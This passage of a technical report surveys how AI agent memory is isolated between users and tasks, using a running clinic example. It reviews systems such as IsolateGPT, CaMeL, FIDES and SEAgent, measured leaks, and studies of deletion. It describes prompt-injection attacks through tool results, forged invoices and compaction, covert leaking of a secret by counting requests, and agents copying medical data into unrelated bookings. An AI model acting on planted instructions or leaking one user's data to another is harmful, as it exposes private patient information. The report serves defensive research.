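where $V(C)$ is everyone who can see the current conversation and $\mathrm{Aud}(F)$ is everyone who was entitled to the fact originally. Rao's private question about Hale has only Rao in its audience, so it stays out of the group chat. If the software cannot tell who is present, it assumes that anyone might be and admits only public facts.

In Liu's tests, no forbidden fact entered the context in any of 79 synthetic scenarios. Liu acknowledges that this result holds by construction, since the system applies a fixed rule. Applying the rule everywhere the system could read memory was harder. Summaries of people or things in the system's knowledge graph could combine facts meant for different audiences without recording where each fact came from. The system therefore withholds those summaries from everyone except the agent's owner.

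### How products scope memory

Consumer assistants such as ChatGPT generally tie memory to an account. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic also began letting users of ChatGPT and Claude keep one project's memory separate from the rest of their account's. An account is a reasonable boundary when it belongs to one person, but it offers no protection if both doctors use the clinic's single login.

Products for developers leave more of the choice open. Mem0's *AI Memory Tools for Multi-Tenant Data Isolation in Enterprise Products* (July 2026) describes scoping memory by user, session or organisation, combined with metadata filters. It is a marketing page, and its claim to guarantee isolation is the company's own. Still, it sensibly argues that developers who build the filter themselves, instead of using a dedicated product, have to remember to add a tenant's identifier to every query.

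Memory frameworks also differ in whether they key records by user or by agent. Mem0 keys its records by user, while Letta keys its long-term archive by agent, according to *memorywire*, a proposal for a common format (Munirathinam, 2026). The difference hardly matters if a developer gives every doctor their own agent. But if the whole clinic talks to one agent, an archive keyed by agent would hold Rao's, Lind's and Marsh's records together.

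AWS's *AGENTSEC01-BP01 Implement memory isolation and integrity controls*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, combines a partition with a second check. The developer writes a namespace template with a placeholder for the user, which the system fills in when it makes the call. A separate access policy lists the namespaces the agent may access, and denies the request if the agent builds the wrong name. The policy must be narrow to help, since one that covers every doctor's namespace would accept a request for Rao's namespace from Marsh's session. AWS objects to sharing namespaces by default, which its *Secure agent memory and state* places at the lowest of five maturity levels. It accepts shared namespaces that a team has designed and authorised, such as product information for all support agents.

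According to Liu, some self-hosted personal agents, such as OpenClaw and Hermes Agent, keep one global memory and use a list of approved people to control who may talk to the agent. This works well when the agent has only one user. But once the owner approves a colleague, the list doesn't limit which memories the agent uses to answer them.

### When one route lacks the check

Programs usually read memory in several ways. They search it, fetch single records by identifier, export it and summarise it, and each route needs the same check. Margalit and colleagues found a route without that check in MemClaw, their own service.

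MemClaw has three levels of separation. A tenant is a customer organisation, a fleet is a group of agents within it, and each agent may also have private records. To test these levels, the researchers set up four fleets of six agents inside one tenant. One agent in each fleet stored two secrets, one for its fleet and one for itself alone. Each of the 24 agents then tried to find all eight secrets, for a total of 192 attempts. The rules permitted 28 of these and forbade 164.

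Agents could search for a secret or fetch it directly if they had its identifier. The bulk test of fetching used a key for the whole tenant, so it correctly returned every record. The researchers therefore ran a smaller test with individual agents' keys. On 30 May 2026, one agent fetched a record from another fleet, although it had permission to work in its own fleet but not to read from others.

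The service correctly identified the agent making the request, but the code that fetched the record checked only the tenant. If the clinic had been the tenant, with each doctor's agent in a separate fleet, Lind's agent could have read Rao's record once it had the record's identifier. Identifiers often appear in logs and links, and programmers don't usually treat them as secrets.

The researchers disclosed the fault, and the service repaired it on 31 May. They then repeated the test with 96 fetches. All 36 attempts to read another fleet's records without permission failed, while all 36 by agents with permission succeeded. The service now answers a forbidden request with "not found", so the caller cannot tell whether the record exists.

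Search also leaked, although it had a filter. It returned the secret in 72 of the 164 attempts that the rules forbade, or 44%, and failed to return it in 4 of the 28 attempts that the rules permitted. Margalit and colleagues say the filter ran alongside similarity ranking and only partly took effect. A separate experiment on the same service found no leaks between fleets in 80 searches, so the true rate is uncertain. The test repeated after the repair covered only fetching by identifier.

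The study has limits, which its authors mostly point out. They were testing their own product, and nobody can reproduce the original fault now that the service has changed. All the tests ran inside one tenant, so they provide little evidence about the separation between customers. The builders of a service designed for controlled sharing missed a check like this, which suggests that others will too.

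### Leaks beneath the memory store

Separate stores do not help if they share an underlying component. In the best-known case, which predates agent memory, some ChatGPT users saw the titles of other people's conversations on 20 March 2023. OpenAI's *March 20 ChatGPT outage* traced the fault to redis-py, an open-source library that the company's servers used to read cached user information.

The servers sent requests to the cache over shared connections, and each connection returned answers in order. besthub.dev's *How a Redis Client Bug Exposed ChatGPT Users’ Data* explains that if a server cancelled a request after sending it but before collecting the answer, the answer stayed in the connection, and the next request could receive it. This usually caused an error, but occasionally the leftover data was the right type for the next request, and the server accepted it. A change that OpenAI made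 that day had sharply increased the number of cancelled requests.

About 1.2% of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers active during the affected period may have had personal details exposed, including their names, email addresses and the last four digits of their card numbers. The data had been stored under the correct users but was mixed up when it was returned. OpenAI supplied a patch to the library's maintainers and added checks that cached data belonged to the user requesting it.

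Some caches for language models share answers between users by design. A semantic cache returns a saved answer to anyone who asks a similar enough question, so Lind could receive an answer saved for Rao that contains Hale's details. tianpan.co recommends including the tenant's identifier in the key of every cache, even those a software framework added without the developer's knowledge. The clinic's keys would also need the user's identifier, because Rao and Lind belong to the same tenant.

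Language model providers run another kind of cache, which can leak information about users' prompts through timing. A model has to process the whole prompt before it produces its first word. If many prompts begin with the same text, the provider can save the result of processing that text and reuse it, so the reply starts sooner. An attacker who sends a guess and gets an unusually fast start can infer that someone recently sent a prompt beginning the same way. The attacker has to guess the prompt from the beginning, so the method is better at confirming a suspicion than at discovering something unknown.

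In February 2025, Chenchen Gu and colleagues at Stanford University reported that seven commercial providers, including OpenAI, shared caches between customers. Several providers changed their systems in response, and some stopped sharing caches between organisations. That change would not separate Rao from Marsh, because their requests reach the provider through the same clinic account. Marsh would still have to reproduce everything before Rao's question in the prompt, which is difficult if the agent puts retrieved records first.

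Tools can also mix up users' data. In May 2025 Asana, which makes project-management software, released a connector that let AI agents read its customers' data. On 4 June the company discovered a bug that could show one organisation's information to the connector's users in another. It took the connector offline and restored it on 17 June after fixing the bug. A separate memory for each user would not have stopped this leak, because the wrong data arrived as an ordinary tool result. An agent that saved the result would have put another organisation's data in its own user's store, where the data would have passed every later ownership check.

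## The case for separating tasks and tool results

Separate stores keep Marsh out of Rao's records, but they do not separate Rao's own tasks from each other. Suppose Rao asks about Hale's blood thinner and then, in the same session, asks the agent to book a restaurant for a staff dinner. The restaurant needs only a name, a time and the number of guests. But the model filling in the booking form still has Hale's test results in its context window, and it could include them in the box for special requests.

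*IsolateGPT* (Wu, Roesner and colleagues, 2024) demonstrates a leak like this without an attacker. An agent running on GPT-4 had one app for medical appointments and another for flights. The user arranged a doctor's appointment, mentioning recent heart surgery, hypertension and asthma, and then asked for a flight from Irvine to Paris. The flight app's description called for any personal information already on record, and the model put the user's medical history into the flight booking.

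Supporters of task separation conclude that separating memory by user alone is too coarse. They want the agent to have only the data its current task needs, even when the user is allowed to see far more. Security engineers call this principle least privilege.

### What operating systems do and agents do not

Operating systems faced a similar problem when several programs first shared one computer. They run each program as a process with its own memory, which other processes cannot read. If a script runs two programs in turn, the second receives only what the first explicitly passes on, for example through a temporary file.

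*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) compares an agent to an operating system. It treats the language model as an untrusted user and the software around the model as the kernel, the core of an operating system that controls access to everything else. Tools correspond to the requests that programs make to the kernel, and the context window corresponds to memory. Most agents keep the results of every tool call in one context window, which is like running every program in the same memory. Each step can read what earlier steps left there, so text an attacker plants in one result can influence all the steps that follow.

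The researchers found no deliberate isolation between tasks in the four open-source agents they examined: OpenClaw, IronClaw, Nanobot and NemoClaw. Compaction sometimes removed old details, but only as a side effect of saving space.

The researchers also tested whether one skill, an add-on that teaches an agent a new job, could read a secret that another skill had written to a file. It could on OpenClaw, Nanobot and NemoClaw, and the test did not apply to IronClaw. On OpenClaw, the leak occurred with all four language models tested, including GPT-5.5. Because they counted an attack as successful if it worked once in three attempts, the results show that the leak is possible with ordinary settings, but not how often it happens.

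Pirch and colleagues suggest giving each tool call a context that contains only the data it needs, with explicit inputs and outputs. The simplest way to separate tasks is to clear the context after each one, but Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, point out that this makes the agent less useful. In their example, a user asks an agent to comment on a software issue and then to summarise it. If the agent clears its context between the two tasks, it has to start again. A practical design therefore needs a safe way to carry selected results from one context to another.

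### A fresh context for each task

IsolateGPT, the system that Wu and colleagues built, runs each app in a separate compartment called a spoke, with its own instance of a language model and its own memory. A central hub connects the spokes.

1. The hub receives the request. A language model in the hub chooses the restaurant app, and the hub selects the stored data that the app seems to need.
2. The hub shows Rao that data and asks her permission to share it. It then opens a spoke for the restaurant app and passes on the request and the approved data. Hale's results stay behind.
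3. The spoke's model plans the booking. If it needs to check a date in Rao's calendar, it asks the hub for that function because it cannot contact the calendar app directly.
4. The hub supplies a format for the request and the reply, such as a date in one direction and a yes or no in the other. Ordinary software checks each message and drops any that do not fit.
5. With Rao's consent, the hub passes the request to the calendar's spoke and brings back the answer.

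The restricted format prevents most leaks at the fourth step, because a field that accepts only a date can't hold Hale's diagnosis or a hidden instruction. Rao has to check free-text messages herself or give standing permission, since they could contain either. Even if she gives standing permission, the system prompts her before an app does anything irreversible, such as sending an email.

In the flight test, IsolateGPT's hub still selected the medical details for the flight app. The leak stopped because the user refused permission, and the app then had to ask for the missing information. Isolation gave the user a chance to block a leak that would otherwise have happened without their knowledge, but this helps only if the user reads the permission request.

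Wu and colleagues also ran 1,598 attacks in which apps tried to take control of each other or steal data. Of these, 20.2% succeeded against a version of the system without isolation. With isolation, 7.6% led to a permission request, always with a warning, and a user who always refused would have stopped them all. The two versions scored the same on ordinary tasks, and isolation added less than 30% to the running time for about three-quarters of the queries.

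Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026) later reported less favourable results in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*. IsolateGPT's task success rate was up to 34% below that of an unprotected agent, and it wrongly flagged up to 20% of legitimate actions in tasks that used several tools. They also attacked it successfully by planting text in a database that it searched. They were promoting a rival system, but the weakness follows from IsolateGPT's design, because the hub keeps a record of everything the user has done and relies on a language model to plan from it.

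In 2023, the software developer Simon Willison proposed a stricter arrangement that splits the agent into two models. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) describes a privileged model that can use tools but never sees untrusted data, which is read by a quarantined model without tools. Suppose Rao asks whether an outside laboratory's report shows that Hale's kidneys have got worse. The quarantined model reads the report in a fresh context and returns only yes or no. Text hidden in the report could make that answer wrong, but it could not make the agent send anything.

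A fresh context controls what the model can read during a task, but not where the results go afterwards, especially once the agent has saved them.

### Labels that travel with data

Information flow control labels each piece of data and uses the labels to restrict where the data may go. A confidentiality label lists who may read the data, and an integrity label records whether it came from a trusted source. Software outside the model updates the labels when the agent combines data, then checks them before the agent sends any data out.

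Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, give the rule for combined data. If $R(x)$ is the set of people who may read $x$, then

$$R(x\text{ combined with }y)=R(x)\cap R(y).$$

Suppose Rao and the clinic's pharmacist may read one note, and the pharmacist and Lind may read another. Only the pharmacist may read a summary of both, because it could reveal something from the first note to Lind or from the second to Rao. If Rao is A, the pharmacist is B and Lind is C, the summary's permitted readers are $\{A,B\}\cap\{B,C\}=\{B\}$.

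The software usually cannot determine which parts of its context a model used, so it treats the model's output as a combination of everything the model read. For integrity, one untrusted source makes the whole combination untrusted. Before a tool sends data, the software checks that every recipient is authorised to read it, much as Liu's rule does for the people in a conversation. *Flowsh* (2026), a command shell for agents, uses the same condition.

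Girrens and Wang extend these labels to stored results. In their system, SPA, Hale's laboratory results would go through these steps.

1. Storage. On Monday the database returns Hale's results, and the software labels them as readable only by Rao. SPA stores the results, their label and a short description separately.
2. Planning. On Tuesday Rao asks the agent to book Hale an appointment through an outside service. The model sees the description of the stored results but not the results themselves. It writes a complete plan before any tool runs.
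3. Checking. Suppose the plan would attach the results to the booking request. The software follows the labels through each step and finds that data for Rao alone would go to the booking service. It rejects the plan, so the outgoing call never happens.
4. Retrieval. If the plan would only show the results to Rao, it passes the check. The software then fetches them with their original label and follows the plan exactly.

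SPA does not let the model revise a rejected plan. If it did, the model could keep changing an unsafe plan until one version passed.

No attack succeeded against SPA on AgentDojo, a benchmark that hides instructions in the tool results of simulated office, travel, banking and messaging tasks. On a version with several linked requests, 0.2% of attacks succeeded, although the checks also stopped many legitimate tasks. SPA assumes that the user's own request is trustworthy, so these tests cover attacks through tools but not attacks by someone like Marsh.

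Labels also depend on how they are assigned. Labelling results by who requested them, for example, would not have caught the mix-up in Asana's connector.

### CaMeL and FIDES

Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues published CaMeL, short for Capabilities for Machine Learning, in 2025. It uses Willison's two models and adds labels to the data they handle. The privileged model turns the user's request into a program in a restricted form of Python. As the program runs, the quarantined model extracts values from untrusted text. The software labels each value with its source and permitted readers, and checks those labels against a tool's policy before each call to that tool.

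In CaMeL, text in a tool result cannot change the program because the privileged model never reads it. But Girrens and Wang note that CaMeL's protection of confidential data depends on someone writing a correct and complete policy for each tool. Without policies, according to *Language-Based Agent Control*, CaMeL keeps its two models but does not check data flows.

Tallam and Miller (2025), who work for the security company SentinelAI, report in *Operationalizing CaMeL* that CaMeL completed 67% of AgentDojo's tasks. They propose several additions to the system and warn that a program can reveal a secret without sending it. If the program repeats a harmless request once for each unit of a secret number, anyone who counts the requests learns the number. They also warn that the quarantined model could take more than ten seconds to read ten emails at GPT-4's speeds.

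FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, lets the model plan as it goes. FIDES keeps one label for the whole context. When a tool result would make that label more restrictive, FIDES stores the result in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can pass the variable to another tool without reading it, ask a quarantined model about it, or open it, which makes the context's label stricter.

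Suppose Rao asks the agent to book a follow-up if the outside laboratory's report recommends one. The quarantined model reads the report and outputs yes or no. If the output is yes, the quarantined model extracts the suggested date into a second variable, which goes straight to the booking tool. The planning model reads only the yes or no.

FIDES guarantees explicit secrecy, which is weaker than non-interference. It stops the agent from copying protected data to someone who may not read it, but it does not stop people from drawing conclusions from what the agent does. If the agent books Hale into an HIV clinic only when his test is positive, anyone who sees the booking can infer the result. Costa and colleagues consider non-interference too strict for practical use because an agent that had read anything confidential could hardly use any tool with effects that outsiders might see.

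The researchers tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. By their own count, which excluded cases the benchmark had misjudged, 152 attacks succeeded against a basic agent. FIDES without policy checks reduced the number to 21, and adding the checks reduced it to zero. The table gives the percentage of tasks each agent completed when not under attack.

| Tasks | Basic agent, no checks | Basic agent with checks | FIDES with checks |
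|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Slack messaging | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |

With the four groups weighted equally, the basic agent completed 84% of tasks without the checks and 42% with them. FIDES completed 50% with the checks, so variables recovered only some of the lost tasks. Travel was an exception because the policies already allowed most of its tools, and GPT-4o often mishandled the variables. With o1, a stronger OpenAI model of the time, FIDES's score on travel rose from 41% to 68%. Current models would probably do better still, but a better model can't fix every failure. Many of the banking tasks require the agent to follow instructions in a file, which the policies forbid.

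The zero might not hold in a clinic. AgentDojo has no security labels, so the researchers marked a field as untrusted if any of the benchmark's attacks used it, and a clinic would have no list of the fields attackers would use. In these tests, FIDES created variables only for untrusted data, not for confidential data, so the completion rates don't show how well the agent would work if it had to hide patients' records from its own planning model.

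### Rules that the agent cannot override

Ji and colleagues' system, SEAgent, uses mandatory access control, in which an administrator sets rules that neither the model nor the user can override. The administrator labels whole agents, tools and databases instead of individual values. The clinic might mark its patient database as sensitive and its booking service as external, then forbid any flow of data from the database to the service. SEAgent records each step in a graph of information flows. When a proposed action matches a rule, SEAgent can block it, ask the user or let it continue. Its SEMemory component tracks context between turns of a conversation, so data from an earlier turn stays in the graph.

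Ji and colleagues also conclude that an agent must isolate different users' contexts. In a simulated smart home, they put the owner's request to read guests' messages in the same prompt as a guest's instruction to open the front door. The attack often succeeded even with SecAlign, a method that trains models to resist planted instructions. Rao and Lind would therefore still need separate stores even if the agent also separated its tasks.

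No attack succeeded against SEAgent on AgentDojo or on InjecAgent, a similar benchmark, and SEAgent completed about as many tasks as an unprotected agent. Ji and colleagues measured usefulness on different benchmarks from those used for FIDES, so the two results can't be compared directly, although SEAgent's looks much better. SEAgent's labels are also less precise. With one rule for the whole patient database, SEAgent can't give the booking service Hale's name while withholding his HIV test.

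In October, *ClawMMU* (Hu, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2026) proposed a system modeled on the part of a computer that checks permissions whenever a program uses memory. The system labels every piece of agent memory with its owner, the tasks and sessions that may use it, its sources, and its authority, meaning what it may justify the agent in doing. Suppose the clinic's agent finds an invoice online that contains an attacker's bank details. The system would check the invoice's label at four points.

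1. When the invoice enters the context, the software marks it as evidence, the lowest level of authority. The model may read it, but nothing in it can authorise an action.
2. When the agent saves a summary, the summary takes the lowest authority among its sources. It is still only evidence, even though the agent wrote it.
3. When the agent retrieves the summary, the software checks whether anyone has withdrawn the invoice. Each source has a counter that goes up by one when its owner revokes or corrects it. If the clinic has reported the invoice as forged, its counter is now higher than the number stored with the summary, and the software stops trusting the summary's label.
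4. When the agent tries to pay, the software traces the account number back to the invoice. It blocks the payment unless the owner approves.

Hu and colleagues also build each compartment for one owner and one set of tasks. Rao's notes on Hale would stay out of the restaurant booking unless she explicitly allowed the two compartments to share a context. The agent can use anything it derives from several sources only in tasks where it can use all of those sources. This applies the rule for combined readers to tasks.

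According to Hu and colleagues, CaMeL checks tool arguments only within one run, whereas ClawMMU's labels would last across sessions and remain after an old checkpoint is restored. But ClawMMU hasn't been implemented, so there are no attack results. Its designers also say it doesn't guarantee the confidentiality of anything the model may read. Compartments would reduce the data the model can read, but the clinic would still need rules about who may receive the rest.

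All these systems depend on software that the agent cannot bypass. *AgentKernel* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) argues that many current products do not meet this requirement because they run their security checks in the same process as the agent. Such a check may approve the stated details of a tool call but miss what a program started by that tool does. AgentKernel would put a separate security layer around the agent to establish who is acting, label incoming content, preserve the labels in memory and compare each approved action with what the computer does. The paper supports this proposal with a security analysis and comparisons with other systems.

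### When labels spread too far

The main objection to information flow control is that labels accumulate until the agent can share almost nothing. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls this label explosion. Each new source can only reduce the set of permitted readers. If the clinic's agent summarises the week from a note that only Rao may read and a note that only Lind may read, then

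$$\{\text{Rao}\}\cap\{\text{Lind}\}=\varnothing,$$

and nobody may read the summary. Rao's restaurant booking has the same problem if it shares a context with Hale's results. A message asking for a table for six contains nothing about Hale, but the model wrote it after reading his results, so the software treats it as readable only by Rao and blocks it.

Fresh contexts solve the restaurant problem because a model that has never read Hale's results writes a message that doesn't carry their label. Variables do the same within a single task by holding tool results where the model doesn't read them. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) gives this as the reason CaMeL and FIDES keep untrusted data away from the planning model. Neither method helps with the weekly summary, which has to draw on both doctors' notes.

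Some researchers try to make the labels more precise. Costa and colleagues describe a method that finds which messages influenced an answer and regenerates the answer from those alone, so the new answer carries fewer restrictions. *GIF* (2026) estimates how strongly each labelled part of the context affected the output, and a language model uses that estimate and other evidence to allow or deny the action. These methods would permit more legitimate work, but they rely on estimates, which can be wrong.

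The usual answer is declassification, a deliberate exception to the rules. Suppose Rao tells the agent to send Hale's kidney results to a hospital specialist who is not on the list of readers. *Flowsh* describes a policy that permits a message if every recipient may read the data or if the instruction came from a trusted context, meaning that nothing untrusted had influenced the decision. If the agent had read an outside laboratory's report before choosing the recipient, the exception would not apply, because text in the report might have supplied the address. Security researchers call this robust declassification. It protects Hale from an attacker but not from a mistake by Rao.

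FIDES can also relax the rules for answers that carry little information, such as a yes or no. This works well against planted instructions, which are too long to fit in such an answer, but less well for keeping secrets, because a secret like Hale's HIV result can itself be a yes or no. Small releases also add up, since twenty yes-or-no answers can distinguish $2^{20}$ possibilities, or about a million, which is enough to identify any six-digit patient number.

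*Agent libOS* (2026) keeps exceptions narrow by making each approval valid only once, for one sender, one destination and one exact message. The paper does not claim non-interference, and the system cannot control what the recipient does with the message.

Someone also has to decide which exceptions to approve. Pirch and colleagues warn that people tire of permission requests and tend to grant more access than necessary. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) gives the decision to a separate language model, which compares the proposed message with the protected records and approves it only if the two are unrelated. *Agent libOS* lets such a model block a release or refer it to someone else, but not approve it.

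Even harmless information may need an exception. For example, Rao's correction about dose units would carry the same label as Hale's results because both came from one session. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes securely approving such exceptions as a longstanding challenge.

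## The case for deleting data when a task or session ends

Labels and compartments control where Hale's results may go for as long as the agent keeps them. Supporters of early deletion want the agent to discard them, because nobody can extract data it no longer holds. *Memory Management, Delete When Able, Encrypt or Purge Stored Prompts and Results*, part of a security guide from the American research organisation RAND, recommends disabling, encrypting or purging stored memory, including tool results from earlier sessions, once it is no longer needed.

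Deletion also limits the damage when another defence fails. If the clinic's ownership filter breaks on Thursday, Marsh can reach only what the agent has kept until then. But deletion doesn't protect data that the agent is still using. If a hidden instruction in a laboratory report makes the agent send out Hale's results during Rao's task, deleting them an hour later won't recover the copy.

### Four ways to delete

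An agent with session-only memory starts each session with nothing from the last one. If Lind asked for recent work on Thursday, the agent would find no trace of Rao's question in the history or in long-term memory. The spreadsheet in the working folder and any cached copy of the table would remain unless the software cleared them too. Rao would also have to explain the dose units again in every session.

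An expiry date suits access that ends at a known time. Any notes the agent writes about Hale while Lind covers for Rao could expire when Rao's leave ends. An attacker can still extract them before then, and the expiry date applies only to the record it is set on. If the agent uses the notes in a monthly summary on the Friday, the summary may last much longer than they do.

Merging entries can also cause data the user wanted to keep to expire. In tests reported in *Ask, Forget, Repair* (2026), agents sometimes merged a user's own account of something with a note planted by an attacker. The merged entry became untrusted and due to expire, much as combined data takes the strictest label among its sources. With Claude Sonnet, 12% of requests then lacked a necessary detail, compared with 2% under a stricter design. Keeping trusted and untrusted entries separate during merging removed the problem.

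The agent can also purge each tool result after using it. Like tool-result clearing, this would remove Hale's table but leave the question and the query that name him. The purge has to happen before compaction, which may copy his HIV test into a summary. If Rao asks a follow-up question, the agent has to query the database again.

Finally, Rao could tell the agent to forget what she asked about Hale. Current memory software handles such requests badly. *Can Agents Forget When Asked?* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested six memory systems on 135 requests in long simulated conversations. Each conversation had a matching version without the request, so that systems got credit only for forgetting facts they had stored. To pass, a system had to withhold the fact under several kinds of questioning, keep unrelated memories and still be able to learn similar facts. No system passed more than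 1.5% of requests, and most passed none.

The test is strict, since one wrong answer fails the whole request. On direct questions alone, the systems were credited with forgetting in 7% to 41% of cases, depending on the system and the model. Many never acted on the request. A simple retrieval system stores the request like any other message, so the clinic's agent would gain a new record saying that Rao wanted the conversation about Hale forgotten. Other systems deleted too much. LangMem, running on GPT-5.6 Luna, removed facts nobody had asked it to forget, including a user's street address.

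With a delete button for a particular record, the model would not have to interpret Rao's request, but any copies the agent had made would remain.

### Copies in summaries

*Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents*, a Workday study that plants random secrets in an agent's memory, also measures what remains after different forms of deletion. After deleting a secret, the researchers ask the agent for it directly and indirectly, as in their extraction tests. The results below are for an agent that summarises each conversation as a list of key facts.

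| What the software does | Secrets recovered, Gemma 3 12B | Secrets recovered, GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Deletes nothing | 21% | 20% |
| Deletes the secret from the original text only | 21% | 22% |
| Also rewrites the summary from the cleaned text | 0% | 0% |
| Deletes the secret from every copy | 0% | 0% |
| Replaces the secret with a redaction mark in every copy | 0% | 0% |

When the agent also kept a summary, cleaning the original text made no measurable difference because the summary still held the secret. All three methods that also changed the summary worked. When the agent stored only raw conversations, cleaning them reduced recovery from 79% and 70% to zero. Summaries therefore make a secret harder to extract but also harder to delete.

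The deletion test covered only 50 conversations and two fairly small models. The 20% figure probably understates the problem for ordinary facts, such as Hale's weak kidneys, because a summary is less likely to drop them than to drop a random string.

In *AfterDeleteBench*, Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues (2026) used summaries that repeated the original text word for word. After they deleted the original, one direct question recovered the secret from a small Qwen model in 64% to 68% of cases. A matching agent that had not seen the secret never produced it. In another test, the memory held a secret code only as three separate parts and a rule for joining them. Three models rebuilt the code in 62% to 99% of cases, although a search of the memory for the complete code would have found nothing.

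### Copies beneath the memory

Some copies remain in files that the agent never searches. In *Forget the Lineage*, Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane (2026) gave Mem0 six messages containing three secrets, then searched for the related memories and deleted every match. Afterwards, no live memory mentioned a secret, but all three secrets were still on disk. Mem0 keeps the text of deleted memories in a history database, and deleted rows remained in the file behind its search index. Marsh could not read these files by typing requests to the agent, but someone who stole the disk or a backup could.

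Embeddings can also outlast their records. Some search indexes only mark an embedding as deleted and leave its numbers in the file, and *Ghost Vectors* (2026) found that an attacker with the file can still reconstruct the content from them. *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (Elaasar and Lopes, 2026) tested one such attack on texts of 60 to 80 characters. The attack recovered the exact wording, apart from capitals and spacing, of 47.4% of health-related instructions from embeddings made by an OpenAI model. Rao's question about Hale could easily be that short, so deleting the text but keeping the embedding would give Hale little protection from someone who had the index.

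### Facts that other records imply

Even deleting every copy of a fact may not hide it. If Hale's HIV test was positive and the agent erased the result everywhere, a booking at an HIV clinic and a prescription for antiretroviral drugs would still reveal it.

*MemCut* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could still infer secrets after researchers deleted the messages stating them. The study used 456 secrets in long conversations. One or more messages stated each secret, and several ordinary messages implied it when read together. The researchers deleted the explicit messages and everything derived from them. Models given all the surviving evidence still worked out the secret in 85% to 99% of cases. Agents using the same models answered questions about the secrets correctly less often after the deletion, by 12 to 50 percentage points, often because their search missed the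 surviving evidence.

The researchers then let a language model choose ten more messages to delete from twenty that the agent's own search had found. The secret could still be recovered in 39% to 76% of cases. Five well-chosen deletions would have been enough for any secret, but the search often failed to find the right messages. Zhang and colleagues deliberately gave each secret about eight pieces of evidence, so the results show how hard cleanup is when such evidence exists, but not how often it occurs in real conversations.

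Pictures can reveal a deleted fact in the same way. *MEMLEAK* (Wang and Zhang, 2026), a separate study from Mudgal and colleagues' paper of the same name, tested agents that store images as well as text. Wang and Zhang created 113 fictional users with 20 facts each, half of which the agent later had to forget. They generated images for 38 of these users and tested 300 deleted facts that the images might reveal. A model that can read images answered a question about each fact, and a panel of three models voted on whether the answer revealed it.

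| What the model could use after the deletion | Facts recovered |
|---|---|
| The deleted fact's own images | 48.7% |
| Only images stored with other facts | 12.0% |
| Images left after deletion by meaning | 2.0% |
| Only the text of other facts | 18.3% |
| Nothing from the user's memory | 0% |

In one case, the agent deleted a user's preference for diving in warm tropical water, along with the images attached to it. The model still inferred the preference from the remaining images, which showed a dive watch, a coral reef and a tropical coastline. Nearly half of the facts that leaked through the remaining images did not leak through the remaining text, so an audit of the text alone would have missed them.

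Deletion by meaning uses another model to flag any remaining images that relate to the deleted fact. It cut the leak from 12.0% to 2.0%, but it flagged 21% of the remaining images for removal, which is a lot to lose for a user who wanted to remove one fact. The method also does not address the 18.3% of facts that other text reveals.

When Wang and Zhang asked four memory systems directly about deleted facts, using users who had no images, they recovered less than 1% of the facts, so this simpler test would have missed most of what could be recovered. Stock photographs gave a similar result to the generated images, recovering 10.6% of facts. The users were still fictional, though, and a real person's own photographs might reveal more or less.

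Wang and Zhang consider a deletion failed if the fact is recovered from the user's remaining data. A designer could reasonably object that someone who keeps pictures of coral reefs has not asked the agent to forget about diving. Their standard makes more sense for an HIV result, because the point of deleting it is to stop other people from finding out.

An agent may also turn past requests into a profile of its user. The survey *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (2026) notes that a claim in such a profile can remain in use after the conversation it came from is gone. After Monday, the clinic's agent might record that Rao prefers lower doses for patients with weak kidneys. The note does not name Hale, but it came from his case and may outlast every record of it. According to *MEMOREPAIR* (2026), cached outputs and learned skills can also outlast their source.

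### Restrictions that summaries lose

A summary can keep a fact and lose the instruction that came with it. If Rao tells the agent never to mention Hale's HIV test to an insurer, compaction may later produce a summary that includes the test but not her instruction. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) found that compaction in real coding sessions dropped instructions about how to work and what not to do six times as often as descriptions of what to build.

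*Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) gives an example in which compaction drops a user's restriction and restates the task as deleting promotional and spam emails. It proposes extracting such restrictions and storing them apart from the summary. Attackers can also cause this loss, and *Governance Decay* (2026) describes an attack that influences compaction so that the summary leaves out a legitimate rule.

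Ordinary software can lose a record's labels too. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (2026) reports that one memory system rebuilt each merged entry's metadata from a fixed list of fields and silently dropped any information about the entry's origins that was not on the list. If the clinic's agent did this, a note that only Rao may read could lose the label that kept it from Lind.

Checking a finished summary may not catch what it carried over from its sources. In *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) ran 200 pairs of simulated discussions between agents. The first agent was hostile in one discussion of each pair and constructive in the other. Later agents read a running summary and the message they were answering. An automatic detector rated every summary acceptable, but the later agents were still more hostile when the first agent had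 been. Their average toxicity, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.141 in those discussions and 0.001 in the others. A smaller gap of 0.097 remained when they read only the summary.

Rewriting summaries that the detector flagged at the same threshold reduced the gap from 0.140 to 0.086. Cleaning each message before it entered the summary reduced the gap to less than 0.001. Summarising removed the obvious insults that the detector could recognise, but the summary still described a conflict.

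Wang and colleagues measured hostility, not privacy, so their figures don't show how often a summary leaks a medical fact or loses a restriction. The experiment still suggests that data should be cleaned before it is summarised. A filter that looks for the words "HIV test" would catch the table from Hale's chart, but it could miss a summary saying he needs regular checks at a specialist clinic.

### Linking summaries to their sources

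To also delete a fact from summaries, the software needs a record of which summaries used it. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (2026) proposes recording the messages behind each summary and, after a deletion, regenerating the summary from the remaining messages. *Stashbird* (2026) also removes an affected summary from search until the new version is ready. In the clinic, deleting Rao's question would immediately hide the weekly summary from Lind, and the agent would later rewrite it, leaving out Hale.

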